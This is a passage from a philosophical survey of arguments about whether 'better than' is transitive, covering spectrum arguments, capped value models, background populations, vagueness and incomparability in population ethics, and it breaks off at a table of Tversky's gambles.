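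When we compare two worlds, we skip any person who has a gap in either. One world is better than another if its score is higher for at least one of the remaining people and lower for none. Only Alan exists in both A and B, and he is better off in A, so A is better than B. Only Betty exists in both B and C, and she is better off in B, so B is better than C. Only Chico exists in both C and A, and he is better off in C, so C is better than A. This is the same kind of cycle as the one with Tom, Dick and Harry, but A's score is (10, gap, 5) in every comparison.

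Replacing the gaps with zeros, as Dancy suggests doing for principles that do not apply, would remove the cycle. A would then be better than B for Alan but worse for Betty, so neither would be better overall, and the same would hold for the other two pairs.

Muñoz's rule for comparing the lists ranks two outcomes only when nobody loses. If we instead add up the gains and losses of everyone who exists in both outcomes, the same device yields all of Temkin's verdicts about the settlement of a new planet, which rest on the Narrow Person-Affecting View. Adding therefore does not guarantee Transitivity if the dimensions added differ from one pair of outcomes to another.

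### Persson's argument from unfelt differences

Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of “Better/Worse than”*, had already tried to derive failures of Transitivity from the features of outcomes alone. He accepts Temkin's explanation of the Mere Addition Paradox, where inequality is relevant to one comparison but not to another. But he sees no change in which factors are relevant in a series of pleasures or pains, since intensity and duration matter throughout. He suspects that Temkin assumes such a change only because the judgements in the series aren't transitive.

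Persson starts from the idea that a thing's value depends on its other properties, so two things with the same underlying properties must have the same value, but two things with different ones may also have the same value. Suppose that three skin stimulations have strengths of 1, 2 and 3 units, and that a person feels a difference only between stimulations at least two units apart. Stimulations 1 and 2 are then equally painful to her, and so are 2 and 3, but 3 is more painful than 1. "Equally painful" is therefore not transitive, although the painfulness of each stimulation depends only on its strength.

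To extend the argument to "better than", Persson imagines that each stimulation is also slightly shorter than the one before. Stimulation 2 is better than 1 because it is equally painful and shorter. Stimulation 3 is better than 2 for the same reason. But 3 hurts more than 1, and the extra pain may outweigh the shorter duration, in which case 3 is not better than 1.

Temkin accepts that different underlying properties can produce the same value, but his objection still applies, since 2 cannot have the same fixed value as both 1 and 3 if 1 and 3 differ in value. He thinks this becomes obvious when we consider all three at once. He compares the original judgements to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, until someone lays a ruler between them.

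Parfit believed that a pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice, which would allow 2 to be slightly worse than 1 without anybody feeling it. Persson answers the suggestion of an illusion by objecting that pain consists in what we feel, so pains cannot differ in painfulness unless we feel the difference. This is plausible, but it does not answer Temkin's objection about fixed values.

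A threshold rule gives Persson much of what he wants. Suppose the stimulations have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and one is more painful than another if its score is at least two units higher. Then 3 is more painful than 1, but 2 is neither more nor less painful than either of them, and 2 doesn't need two values for this to hold. But under this rule, "equally painful" means only that neither is more painful, not that the two are exactly alike in painfulness, as Persson claimed.

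Temkin also complained that nobody had offered "even the broadest sketch" of a non-numerical Internal Aspects View. Muñoz, who finds Temkin's reply to Persson persuasive, quotes this complaint, and his own lists of numbers are such a sketch. Temkin objected too that Persson's first example relies on steps too small to feel, whereas anyone would notice the steps in a spectrum argument. Muñoz's lists also avoid this objection. In Persson's second example, the steps are noticeable and a difference between distant pains exceeds the sum of the differences between neighbours. This is close to the rule with the squared loss of quality. Temkin said he would welcome a successful version of Persson's view, because it would make Transitivity even harder to defend.

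### Two theories or two notations

Just as fixed scores can reproduce Temkin's cycles, his comparison-dependent scores can reproduce the cycles of a theory with fixed scores. Muñoz shows this for the populations by giving each one a single number in each comparison. A population's value is its total well-being, unless the average quality of life in the alternative is at least 99 points lower, in which case the population's value is infinite. P1 is then worth 10¹³ when compared with P2 and infinitely much when compared with P100. These values rank every pair as the fixed scores do. A general method is to give 1 to the better outcome in each comparison, 0 to the worse, and 1 to both if they are equally good.

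One can therefore ask whether the two theories disagree about anything. John Broome has endorsed the thesis that theories of value are equivalent if they agree, for any two outcomes, on whether each is at least as good as the other. Muñoz calls this the Value Equivalence Thesis and suspects that it is false. He thinks a theory of value should have one dimension for each distinct way things can be good. World B is good partly because Betty is happy in it. If we delete the gaps and compare A with B on Alan's well-being alone, the value of B is just 5, which leaves out Betty's happiness. Similarly, the enormous total of P100 remains something good about it, even when P1 is better. Muñoz therefore prefers fixed scores for both examples, though he admits that he might be "very wrong".

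The argument is good, but Temkin could accept it without giving up much. He can say that Betty's 20 is always a fact about B but contributes to B's value only in some comparisons. Muñoz himself considers this version and calls the full list a "proto-value", from which we work out the value for each comparison. Both theories then contain the same lists and give the same verdicts, but they differ over whether "value" refers to the full list or to the part that counts in a given comparison.

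Handfield distinguishes two readings of the Essentially Comparative View. On the weaker reading, an outcome's own features do not fix a degree of goodness for it. On the stronger, the features of two outcomes do not even determine which is better. Handfield takes ertnog to satisfy only the weaker condition, since the heights and masses of any two objects determine how they rank, but the objects cannot each be assigned a degree on a scale. Muñoz would call an object's pair of height and mass a fixed score. He and Handfield could agree on every fact about ertnog and differ only over what counts as a degree.

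The stronger reading allows rankings that no rule for comparing two fixed scores can produce. In the Mere Addition Paradox, for example, A+ can be better than A when only those two are available, but worse once B is available too. The scores of A and A+ are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only those two scores must rank them the same way. A rule that produces the reversal must also take account of B. Whether to accept such reversals is a question about what is better, not about notation.

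Huemer's argument for Transitivity also needs the premise that degrees of goodness lie on a single line, rather than being lists. Muñoz's fixed lists satisfy both of Huemer's stated premises, since the better outcome has the higher value and no value depends on the comparison, but they still produce cycles. Muñoz thinks that defenders of Transitivity have rarely argued for the further premise. He suggests that they look for a fault in the rules that produce cycles, besides the cycles themselves. Majority rule has an obvious fault of this kind, but it's harder to find one in a rule that gives extra weight to large losses.

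## Limits on how much one kind of good can add

Temkin's shifting values and Muñoz's fixed lists both allow cycles. One can instead reject additive aggregation and keep Transitivity by supposing that each kind of good can add only a limited amount of value to an outcome. A vast number of poor lives then can't outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones, because the total value the poor lives add never exceeds a fixed limit. Each outcome's value is still a single number, so the ranking is transitive. This approach gives up the First Standard View, one of the four premises that cannot all be true.

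### Two ways of combining ideals

In chapter 10 of *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin contrasts two models for combining ideals. On the Standard Model, we score an outcome on each ideal, weight each score by the ideal's importance, and add the results. No score has an upper limit. An outcome that scores 50 on each of four ideals totals 200, so an outcome that scores 201 for utility and 0 for everything else is better. Enough utility can therefore make up for a complete lack of equality and justice.

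On the Capped Model, each ideal has a maximum score. If the maximum for utility is 100, the lopsided outcome totals 100 at most and is worse than the balanced one. Temkin compares this to gymnastics, where a limit on the points for difficulty prevented a spectacular routine from making up for any amount of poor execution. (Gymnastics has since removed the limit on difficulty and kept the one on execution.)

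The Capped Model still adds the scores of different ideals, but a benefit adds less, or nothing, once its ideal is near the ceiling, so a benefit does not add the same amount wherever it occurs. If contributions stop at the ceiling, adding more happy people beyond that point does not make an outcome better, which is hard to believe. Temkin seems to have had this version in mind, but a defender can say instead that contributions shrink as an ideal's score approaches the ceiling, so that the score never reaches it.

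A single ceiling for utility does not by itself block the Repugnant Conclusion. If a larger total always brings the score closer to the ceiling, 1,001 billion people at level 1 still score slightly higher than ten billion at level 100. The smaller population ranks higher overall only if it does better on some other ideal, such as perfection.

To get the result from utility alone, we need different ceilings for different qualities of life. Temkin sketched this idea in his 1996 article, where low-quality lives together add at most 1 and high-quality lives together add at most 10. If a population of excellent lives has a value of 7, no number of lives barely worth living can match it. One can also set separate ceilings for the goods within a life, so that no amount of pleasure from cheeseburgers makes up for the loss of love.

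### Where the series stops improving

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ceiling for each quality of life equals the quality itself, and that n billion people at quality q have a value of

q × n/(n + 3).

The fraction rises towards 1 as the population grows. In the following series, each population is more than twice as large as the one before it and has a quality of life one point lower.

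| Quality of life | People (billions) | Share of ceiling reached | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 7.00 |
| 9 | 17 | 85% | 7.65 |
| 8 | 37 | 92.5% | 7.40 |
| 7 | 77 | 96.25% | 6.74 |

The first step is an improvement, but the second is not. The second would be an improvement if the third population were larger, because 66 billion people at quality 8 have a value just above 7.65. But the next step, to quality 7, could not then be an improvement, because no population at quality 7 can have a value above 7. Temkin's First Standard View fails at this step, since no number of people can make up for the one-point loss in quality.

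Whether more people can make up for a drop in quality depends on how many people there are already. Twenty-three billion people at quality 9 have a value just below 8, so a large enough population at quality 8 would be better. Twenty-four billion have a value of exactly 8, which no population at quality 8 can reach. The model therefore matches the First Standard View for small populations but not for large ones.

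The same kind of ceiling is harder to accept for suffering. If the badness of torture approaches 100 in the same way, it reaches 99 with 297 billion victims, and torturing any number of additional people makes the outcome worse by less than one point. A one-point gain in some other ideal would outweigh all their agony. A defender could put ceilings on goods and not on harms, but that would not solve the problem of the series of pains, because mild discomfort would again outweigh torture if it lasted long enough.

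### The comparison with Zeno

As noted earlier, Voorhoeve and Binmore pointed out in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox* (2003) that an endless series of ever milder pains may never become nearly as mild as a mosquito bite. If there are ceilings on how much one kind of good can add, a series of populations can likewise continue forever without getting near its intended endpoint.

Suppose quality of life can vary continuously. We start with 7 billion people at quality 10, whose value is 7. Fifteen billion at quality 8.5 are slightly better, with a value of about 7.08. Thirty billion at 7.8 are better still, at 7.09, and 60 billion at 7.45 are better again. However long we continue, a larger population can always make up for some slightly lower quality. But the quality never falls to 7, because no population at that quality could have a value above 7, so we never get near lives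 that are barely worth living.

Carlson replies that the claim about small steps has two readings. On the weaker reading, for any outcome there is some slight drop in quality that a longer duration or larger number can outweigh, and the size of the drop may depend on the outcome. The endless series satisfies this reading. On the stronger reading, a longer duration or larger number can always outweigh one particular drop, the same for every outcome. A finite number of equal drops then reaches the lowest quality, so the spectrum argument works. Carlson finds the stronger reading as plausible as the weaker one, and therefore calls the flaw that Voorhoeve and Binmore found merely technical.

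He also replies that people can't distinguish infinitely many intensities of pain, so the steps can't keep shrinking if each pain must be distinguishable from the next. He adds that an opponent of Transitivity could skip general claims and describe a particular series in which every step seems right.

Carlson's repair restores the argument but doesn't refute the Capped Model, on which the stronger reading is false. The model's defender rejects that reading on the grounds that additional lives matter less when there are already many. Many people find this plausible about lives, but it is much less plausible about pain, the subject of the original argument, because the millionth year of agony seems to hurt no less than the first.

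### Worse worlds with higher scores

Michael Huemer, the defender of Transitivity whose argument from the meaning of "better" came up earlier, also rejects ceilings. One of his objections concerns a single ceiling for utility alongside a separate one for equality. Suppose that utility can add up to 100 and equality up to 20. In world E, 99 billion people all live at the low level of 1. In world U, the same number of people live at many different levels, the lowest of which is 1, and the total well-being is about ten times as large. Both worlds are so populous that they come close to the ceiling for utility:

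| | Utility | Equality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World E (everyone at 1) | 99 | 20 | 119 |
| World U (everyone at 1 or higher) | 99.9 | 0 | 99.9 |

E scores higher, although U is better for almost everybody and worse for nobody.

Giving equality less weight doesn't solve the problem, which returns when the populations are larger. If equality can add at most 0.5, U scores higher than E, 99.9 to 99.5. But if both populations are a hundred times larger, their utility scores differ by less than 0.01, and E scores higher again. One could instead say that equality is valuable only when it benefits somebody. The value of equality in E would then depend on whether the alternative is U, so this reply would lead back to the Essentially Comparative View.

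A better answer is to combine utility and equality before applying the ceiling. We subtract a penalty for inequality from total well-being, keep the penalty small enough that raising somebody's level never lowers the result, and apply the ceiling to that result. U now scores higher than E. The drawback is that the ceiling no longer affects how we rank worlds that differ only in utility and equality, because a larger result always gets a higher score. The ceiling matters only when we weigh utility and equality against other ideals such as justice.

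Huemer raises another objection to separate ceilings for each quality of life. If 300 billion people are spread evenly over levels 1 to 10, each level holds 30 billion and, by the formula above, reaches 10/11 of its ceiling. The ceilings sum to 55, so the world has a value of 50. If everyone is at level 10 instead, only that level's ceiling counts, and the value is about 9.9. The spread-out world scores about five times as high, though 270 billion of its people are worse off and nobody is better off.

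The defender can avoid this by letting the ceilings overlap. For each level from 1 to 10, we count the people who have reached *at least* that level. If there are n billion of them, that level adds n/(n + 3) points. When everybody has the same quality of life, this rule gives the values in the series above, so low-quality lives still add at most 1. But a person who rises from level 4 to level 5 now counts at level 5 as well as at levels 1 to 4, so raising anybody makes the outcome better. The world with everyone at level 10 scores 9.90, and the spread-out world scores 9.72.

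This answers the objection but favours inequality. If all 300 billion people are at level 5, the world has a value of 4.95. If half are at level 1 and half at level 9, total well-being is the same but the value is 8.83, because the lower levels are nearly full while the higher ones are still far from full. Adding a separate score for equality to correct this brings back the first objection.

Huemer's third objection is that ceilings make Egyptology relevant to whether to have children. On the rule just described, one more life at level 10 adds a hundredth as much value after 97 billion such lives as after 7 billion. The value your child adds therefore depends on how many people have lived, including the ancient Egyptians, and how well they fared.

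The defender can reply that if contributions shrink without stopping, adding a child with a good life always makes the outcome better. Learning about Egypt can change only how much the child matters compared with other goods. Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, does worse here, since a happy child lowers the average if enough earlier people were happier. The defender can also point out, correctly, that most theories that reject adding let people we cannot affect make a difference. We would still need to ask how many such people there are and what difference they make.

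### When most lives are beyond our influence

An additive theory gives each life a value that depends only on that life's level of well-being, and sums these values. When comparing options, it can ignore everybody who would exist at the same level whatever we chose, because they add the same amount to every option. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) call this group the *background population*. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, they argue that it is probably large enough to make many non-additive theories behave like additive ones.

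Average utilitarianism cannot ignore them. Let the background population have Z members and an average level of c. If our choice adds n people whose total well-being is T, the average changes by

(T − cn)/(n + Z).

When Z is vastly larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the best option is the one with the highest T − cn. Critical-level utilitarianism ranks options the same way. It is an additive theory on which each life counts for its well-being minus c.

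In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, ten billion people are at level 1, and we can either raise them all to level 2 or create many new people at level 1.5. Suppose there would be a trillion new people. With no background population, the average is 2 if we raise the existing people and about 1.5 if we create the new ones. Average utilitarianism therefore favours raising the existing people, and it would do so however many new people we could create. If we add a background population of 100 billion lives with an average level of 0, the averages become 0.18 and 1.36, and the ranking reverses. About 3.4 billion such lives would be enough to reverse it.

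Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other families of theories. Variable value views are the closest of these to the Capped Model, since they multiply average well-being by a function of population size that rises towards a limit. Rank-discounted views order people from worst off to best off and give each person less weight than the one before.

| Non-additive theory | Additive theory it approaches | Condition on the background population |
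|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | Critical-level utilitarianism | Its average level stays the same as it grows |
| Variable value views | Critical-level utilitarianism | Its average level stays the same as it grows |
| Total or average well-being minus a penalty for inequality | Prioritarianism, on which gains to the worse off count for more | The share of people at each level stays the same |
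| Rank-discounting, with weights that level off above zero | Total utilitarianism | The shares stay the same, and nobody affected is below its lowest level |
| Rank-discounting, with weights that shrink geometrically to zero | None | |

The theory in the last row gives nearly absolute priority to the worse off. It also implies that if enough people in the background population are slightly better off than the person added, adding one excellent life can be so bad that no number of even better lives makes up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it seems "crazy" to them.

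How large the background population must be depends on the theory and the options. Variable value views have no general threshold, because the limit they place on the value of population size can take effect at an arbitrarily large population. Tarsney and Thomas therefore estimate how many background lives there are. They assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time and that a tenth of them died each year. Over the 66 million years since the extinction of the dinosaurs, this gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ living humans. Weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the estimate is still about 10¹³.

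These numbers matter most when the size of the future population is at stake. Tarsney and Thomas ask how much well-being the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the number of future people. In their example, ten billion people are at level 1, a future population of 10¹⁷ would be at level 2, the background average is 0, and the risk is 50 per cent. To lower the risk by one in a billion, average utilitarianism would have each living person give up about 0.000000002 points if there were no background population, and 0.000004 if there were 10¹³ background lives. With 10²⁰ background lives, more than the entire future population, the figure is 0.02, or 2 per cent of each living person's well-being. Critical-level utilitarianism gives the same figure in that case.

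Someone who finds the past irrelevant might apply average utilitarianism only to people whom our choices can still affect. This would also answer the objection about the Egyptians, but Tarsney and Thomas show that two people who both accept this theory can reach an outcome that both like less than another they could have reached. Anna acts first and chooses between one early life at level 0 and one later life at level −1. Ben acts after the early life has ended and chooses between three people at level 5 and one person at level 6. If Anna chooses the early life, Ben will ignore it and create the one person at 6, for an average of 3 from Anna's point of view. If she chooses the life at −1, Ben will count it and create the three people at 5, for an average of 3.5. So Anna chooses the life at −1, although both of them would have preferred the early life followed by the three people at 5.

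Large background populations also weaken the main reason for rejecting additive aggregation. Average utilitarianism and variable value views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but Tarsney and Thomas show that these views imply what they call Repugnant Addition. On these views, with a suitable background population, it is better to add enough people whose lives are barely worth living than to add a given number of people with excellent lives. With a different background population, it can be worse to add people with good lives than to add people with bad ones.

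Tarsney and Thomas do not discuss the Capped Model, but the rule with overlapping ceilings behaves similarly. With no background population, a billion people at level 10 have a value of 2.5, while no number of people at level 1 can have a value above 1. If there are already 297 billion people at level 10, a billion more add 0.00033, while 11 billion people at level 1 add 0.00035. Adding the people at level 1 is then better, and the number needed is almost the same as on total utilitarianism, for which more than ten people at level 1 outweigh one at level 10. But the result depends on who is in the background. If the background consists of small animals whose lives are worth close to 0, they do not reach even level 1, so the ceilings for good lives remain unfilled and adding the billion people at level 10 is still better.

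Tarsney and Thomas circulated a first version of these results as a working paper in 2020. Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson argued in 2021 that a broader range of theories has trouble avoiding Repugnant Addition, and in 2022 they examined what background populations imply for policies that affect population size. In the published version of their paper, Tarsney and Thomas leave open how theories with incomparable outcomes, person-affecting theories and theories that reject Transitivity behave when the background population is large. The convergence results therefore do not yet cover the Essentially Comparative View.

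## Denying a step in the spectrum, or distrusting the judgments

A ceiling on value is one way to deny that a longer duration or a larger number can always make up for a slight loss of quality. Another is to let quantity count without limit but hold that at some point in the series it fails to compensate, or that neither of two adjacent outcomes is better than the other. Total utilitarians instead accept every step and distrust the judgement about which end of the series is better. These replies all keep Transitivity, but each rejects a judgement that most people share.

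### Sharp cut-offs

One could hold that any pain above intensity 50 is worse than any pain at or below 50, however long each lasts. This keeps Transitivity and avoids the conclusion that torture is better than a very long mild pain, but it implies that a trillion years of pain at intensity 50 is better than one year at 51.

In *Sorites on What Matters*, Pummer calls this kind of result *hypersensitivity*. It occurs when a slight difference in one sort of property makes a radical difference in another, as when a person deserves hell instead of heaven because she uttered one more mild obscenity.

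Some cut-offs are different. Ninety-nine grains of sand are not at least a hundred grains, but that difference just is the difference of one grain. Someone a day short of her eighteenth birthday may be unable to vote, but the day makes that difference only because of the law. A feather can tip a balanced scale and knock over a row of dominoes, but it does so by causing many further changes. No law gives significance to the drop from intensity 51 to 50, and the drop need not cause anything else, yet it is supposed to outweigh any number of years.

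Ceilings make the change gradual. On the formula in the previous section, matching 7 billion people at quality 10 takes 21 billion at quality 8 or 210 billion at 7.1, and no finite number is enough at 7. But this depends on additional lives adding less and less value, a claim that a defender of sharp cut-offs wants to avoid.

Rejecting Transitivity does not remove hypersensitivity either, as Pummer shows. Let X be ten billion people at quality 100. For each quality from 100 down to 1, we can ask whether some number of people at that quality would be better than X. At 100 the answer is yes, since eleven billion people are better than ten billion. At 1, anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion will say no. If every question in between has a yes-or-no answer, the answer must change somewhere. For example, enough people at quality 60 might be better than X, while no number at 59 would be.

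This reasoning doesn't rely on Transitivity, so Temkin faces the same change if he rejects the Repugnant Conclusion. He can add that enough people at 59 are better than any given population at 60. Larger numbers would then make up for the one-point drop when we compare those two populations with each other, but not when we compare each with X. Pummer thinks it plausible that someone who denies that numbers make up for the drop in the comparisons with X should also deny it in the direct comparison, whatever she believes about Transitivity. If he is right, we have reason to doubt the judgements that generate the cycle without assuming Transitivity, and the cycle is weaker evidence against Transitivity than it seemed.

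A defender of the Essentially Comparative View can answer that different factors are relevant to the comparison with X, but this leaves a threshold unexplained, as in the pain series.

### Vagueness about where the cut-off lies

Few people who believe in a cut-off claim to know where it is. Perhaps it has no exact location, just as no exact number of grains separates a heap from a collection too small to be one. Philosophers call an argument that exploits this a *sorites*, from the Greek word for heap. Ten billion grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so by repetition a single grain is a heap. Everyone agrees that something is wrong with this argument, but they disagree about what. Qizilbash (2005), in *Transitivity and Vagueness*, is one of several philosophers who hope to treat the spectrum as a sorites, which would let them keep both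 Transitivity and the judgement about the two ends.

Parfit objected that sorites and spectrum arguments differ in form, since each step of a sorites is supposed to make no difference, whereas each step of a spectrum is supposed to make things better (or, with pains, worse). Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, answers with a spectrum that vagueness clearly does explain. He stipulates that one pleasure *outdoes* another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. A pleasure of intensity 89 that lasts twenty hours has a greater total intensity than one of intensity 90 that lasts ten hours (1,780 against 900), so the longer pleasure outdoes the shorter if both are ecstatic or neither is. It fails to do so only if the line between ecstatic and not ecstatic falls between 89 and 90, because the shorter pleasure then contains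 ten hours of ecstasy and the longer one contains none.

At each step in the spectrum, a slightly weaker but much longer pleasure seems better than the one before it, because nobody would draw the line between ecstatic and lesser pleasures at exactly that step. Yet a barely noticeable pleasure is never better than an ecstatic one, however long it lasts. "Better than" is transitive, and the puzzle arises only because "ecstatic" is vague.

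Thomas uses supervaluationism, a leading theory of vagueness, to say what happens at each step. On this theory, a statement is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making its vague words exact, false if it holds on none, and borderline otherwise. Suppose that in the pain series from E1 to E100, with E100 lengthened as before, the cut-off between terrible and tolerable pains could acceptably fall in any of the 99 gaps between neighbours, and that we compare pains on the same side of it by their totals. Then each pain is better than the next on 98 of the 99 ways of drawing the line.

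Each step is therefore nearly true, which may be why we accept it. A conclusion that depends on three such steps holds on at least 96 of the 99 ways of drawing the line, so short chains of reasoning are safe. Reasoning through all 99 steps is unsafe, because one of them is wrong wherever the line falls.

Temkin's main objection to the comparison with heaps is that the two series move in different directions. As grains disappear, the collection becomes less and less like a heap, so it's no surprise that it eventually stops being one. In a series of pleasures, by contrast, each item is supposedly better than the last, yet the final item isn't better than the first. Thomas replies that the items do not all definitely get better, and that what changes steadily is the number of ways of drawing the line on which a later item counts as better or worse than the first. In the pain series, E2 is worse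 than E1 on 98 of the 99 ways, E50 is worse than E1 on 50, and E100 on none.

This convincingly explains why people accept every step, but it does less to answer the complaint about hypersensitivity. On each acceptable way of drawing the line, there is still one slight drop in intensity that no duration can outweigh, and only its location is indeterminate. Thomas holds that supervaluationists must accept the same oddity about "ecstatic", and that we shouldn't count it against this particular use of the theory.

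Pummer thinks the content of the two arguments matters. When we can't say whether some grains are a heap, we may know everything about the grains, and "heap" and "not a heap" are just two descriptions of the same situation. We could draw the line anywhere without being puzzled. But "better than X" and "not better than X" seem to describe two different ways things could be. If we drew that line arbitrarily between quality 60 and quality 59, we would still want to know why it belonged there. On this view, it may be unsettled which answer is correct, but a great deal depends on the answer. The objection seems right about the cases that matter here, since whether to prefer a trillion years of one pain to a year of another is not a question about how to use a word.

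An account of what value is must also accommodate vagueness about value. Miriam Schoenfield has argued that if moral facts are fully independent of us, moral vagueness must belong to the world itself rather than to our words or our ignorance. Many philosophers find vagueness in the world hard to accept. Thomas doubts that this difficulty is decisive, because borderline moral cases seem common even apart from spectrums.

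### Incomparable neighbours

A different reply is that some neighbours in the series are incomparable. The following six pains, each lasting three times as long as the one before, show how this could work.

| Outcome | Intensity | Years | Intensity × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| V | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| W | 40 | 9 | 360 |
| X | 30 | 27 | 810 |
| Y | 20 | 81 | 1,620 |
| Z | 10 | 243 | 2,430 |

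Suppose there are three reasonable places to put the cut-off, at intensities 45, 35 and 25. With a cut-off at 45, the ranking from best to worst is W, X, Y, Z, U, V. At 35 it is X, Y, Z, U, V, W, and at 25 it is Y, Z, U, V, W, X. Suppose also that one outcome is better than another only if it ranks higher on all three lists, and that the two are incomparable if the lists disagree.

| | V | W | X | Y | Z |
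|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | U better | incomparable | incomparable | Y better | Z better |
| V | | incomparable | incomparable | Y better | Z better |
| W | | | incomparable | incomparable | incomparable |
| X | | | | incomparable | incomparable |
| Y | | | | | Y better |

U is better than V, and Y is better than Z, as the First Standard View implies. In each of the three middle steps, the two outcomes are incomparable, so we can't chain the steps together to conclude that the torture-like pain U is better than the mild pain Z. Instead, Z is better than U. The relation is transitive because each list is transitive.

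So far this does not explain why V seems better than W. Thomas asks why, if the two were incomparable, we would be tempted to rank them one way and not the other. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) suggest that in such series some outcomes are merely *almost better* than their neighbours. In the table, V ranks above W on two of the three lists, W above X on two, and X above Y on two, though Y ranks above V on all three. "Almost better" can therefore form a cycle even though "better" does not. With a hundred possible cut-offs instead of three, the proportion of lists ranking each outcome above the next would be much closer to one, and it would be easy to mistake "almost better" for "better".

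This reply requires an extreme form of incomparability. Ordinary cases are milder, like those that *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) uses to introduce the idea. Patricia can become an artist or a banker. Neither life seems better for her, but they aren't exactly equal, because adding $1,000 to one salary would not make that life the better one. Presumably a large enough improvement would. But if Y lasted a million years instead of 81, it would still rank above X with the cut-off at 25, so X and Y would remain incomparable. The same is true however long Y lasts. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, conclude that this reply to the typical spectrum argument, whose first item is radically inferior to its last, requires incomparability of this acute kind, which they call radical incommensurability. They accept that the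 reply blocks the argument but regard this requirement as a significant drawback. It closely resembles the drawback of a sharp cut-off, since a slight drop in intensity means that no number of years can make the longer pain worse.

Tarsney and colleagues also use lotteries to argue against incomparability in general. Let W and X be the two incomparable pains above, and let W⁺ be W made a day shorter. Suppose a fair coin decides what two people will suffer.

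| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | W | X | W⁺ | X |
| Person 2 | X | W | W | X |

Person 1 has an even chance of W and X in Lottery 1, and an even chance of W⁺ and X in Lottery 2, which is better for her. Person 2 has an even chance of W and X in both. Lottery 2 is therefore better by a principle called Personal Good. Roughly, under this principle, one lottery is better than another if everyone is equally likely to exist under both, and it gives somebody better odds and nobody worse odds.

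But suppose exchanging W for X in one person's life always leaves us with incomparable outcomes. Then each outcome of Lottery 1 is incomparable with the outcome in which both people get W, and with the one in which both get X. Shortening one of the pains by a day should not change this, so no possible outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any possible outcome of Lottery 1. A principle called Negative Dominance then implies that Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1. Given the assumptions about exchanges and small improvements, we can't accept incomparability, Personal Good and Negative Dominance together. Tarsney and colleagues prove a similar result with groups in place of single people, which also covers series of populations.

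Both principles are attractive. Personal Good requires very little, because odds count as better for someone only if they give her at least as great a chance of reaching every level of life, and a greater chance of reaching some level. Negative Dominance is also weaker than a related principle that compares lotteries separately for heads and for tails. That related principle conflicts with a widely accepted rule for ranking lotteries.

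Someone who believes in incomparability has to reject one of them, and Tarsney and colleagues think Negative Dominance is the natural choice, especially for anyone who understands incomparability as indeterminacy between complete rankings. Lottery 2 is better on all three lists because W⁺ is better than W on all three, even though the lists differ on which of its outcomes are better than which outcomes of Lottery 1. Rejecting Negative Dominance is therefore intelligible, so in the spectrum case I think the unlimited incomparability that Handfield and Rabinowicz describe is the more serious objection. The lottery argument is a bigger problem for defenders of incomparability who accept the stronger principle about heads and tails, since they are also committed to Negative Dominance.

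### Explaining the judgments away

Huemer, who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, explains the judgement about the two ends of the spectrum psychologically. We often judge how bad something is by how much aversion we feel when we imagine it, and a person can feel only so much aversion. Even if a billion years of pain are a thousand times worse than a million years, nobody's reaction is a thousand times stronger. We should therefore expect people to underrate long durations and large populations, whatever the truth about value is.

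Suppose, for example, that the aversion we feel equals intensity multiplied by the base-10 logarithm of one plus the number of years. The year of torture, E1, scores 30.1, and E100, 2⁹⁹ years of barely noticeable discomfort, scores 29.8. We would therefore feel slightly more aversion to the torture, although the discomfort contains about 6 × 10²⁷ times as much pain.

By the same formula, aversion peaks at E51 and falls afterwards, so E61 should feel less bad than E60. Yet people who accept the First Standard View would say that E61 is worse. Ranking outcomes by a single degree of aversion to each cannot produce a cycle. So the aversion Huemer describes can explain the judgement about the two ends of the spectrum, but the judgements about neighbouring outcomes must have another source. He would say that they come from reasoning about duration, and that such reasoning is more reliable than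 feeling. In his view, we should put more trust in abstract principles such as Transitivity, or the principle that an outcome is better if it is better for some people and worse for nobody.

His explanation also covers the series that spreads pain over 4.3 billion people, since we can't imagine billions of victims any better than billions of years. It fits less well with a series that Horta describes in a note. Three weeks of moderate pain seem worse than a month of very mild pain, and two weeks of much more severe pain seem worse again. The series ends with one second of excruciating pain, which many people would prefer to the mild month. All these durations are short and familiar, so the trouble can't be a failure to appreciate enormous numbers. And when we compare the two ends of this series, duration seems to matter more than intensity, which reverses the usual pattern.

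Horta objects to Temkin's mosquito bite example on other grounds. The bites come and go, and many people think that an interrupted pain is less bad than a continuous one. Five seconds of torture every five years for 31.5 million years add up to a year of torture, but a continuous year seems worse. People may therefore prefer sixteen bites a month to torture partly because of the gaps between the bites, and a fair test would use continuous mild pain.

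Voorhoeve distrusts our judgements about the steps as well as the ends. In *Vaulting Intuition* he doubted our judgements about lives of enormous length. In an earlier article, *Heuristics and Biases in a Purported Counterexample to the Acyclicity of 'Better Than'* (2008), he suggested that when two options are similar on one dimension and very different on another, people ignore the first and decide by the second. Neighbouring pains are similar in intensity, so we compare their duration. The pains at the two ends differ greatly in intensity, so we take it into account. This shortcut can produce a cycle, which Huemer's explanation can't do alone.

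But a judgement reached by a shortcut can still be right. At the start of the pain series, multiplying intensity by duration gives the same answer as ignoring intensity. The shortcut gives us reason to doubt a step only where careful weighing would give a different answer.

### What experiments have found

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to catch people using this type of shortcut. He offered them five gambles.

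| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
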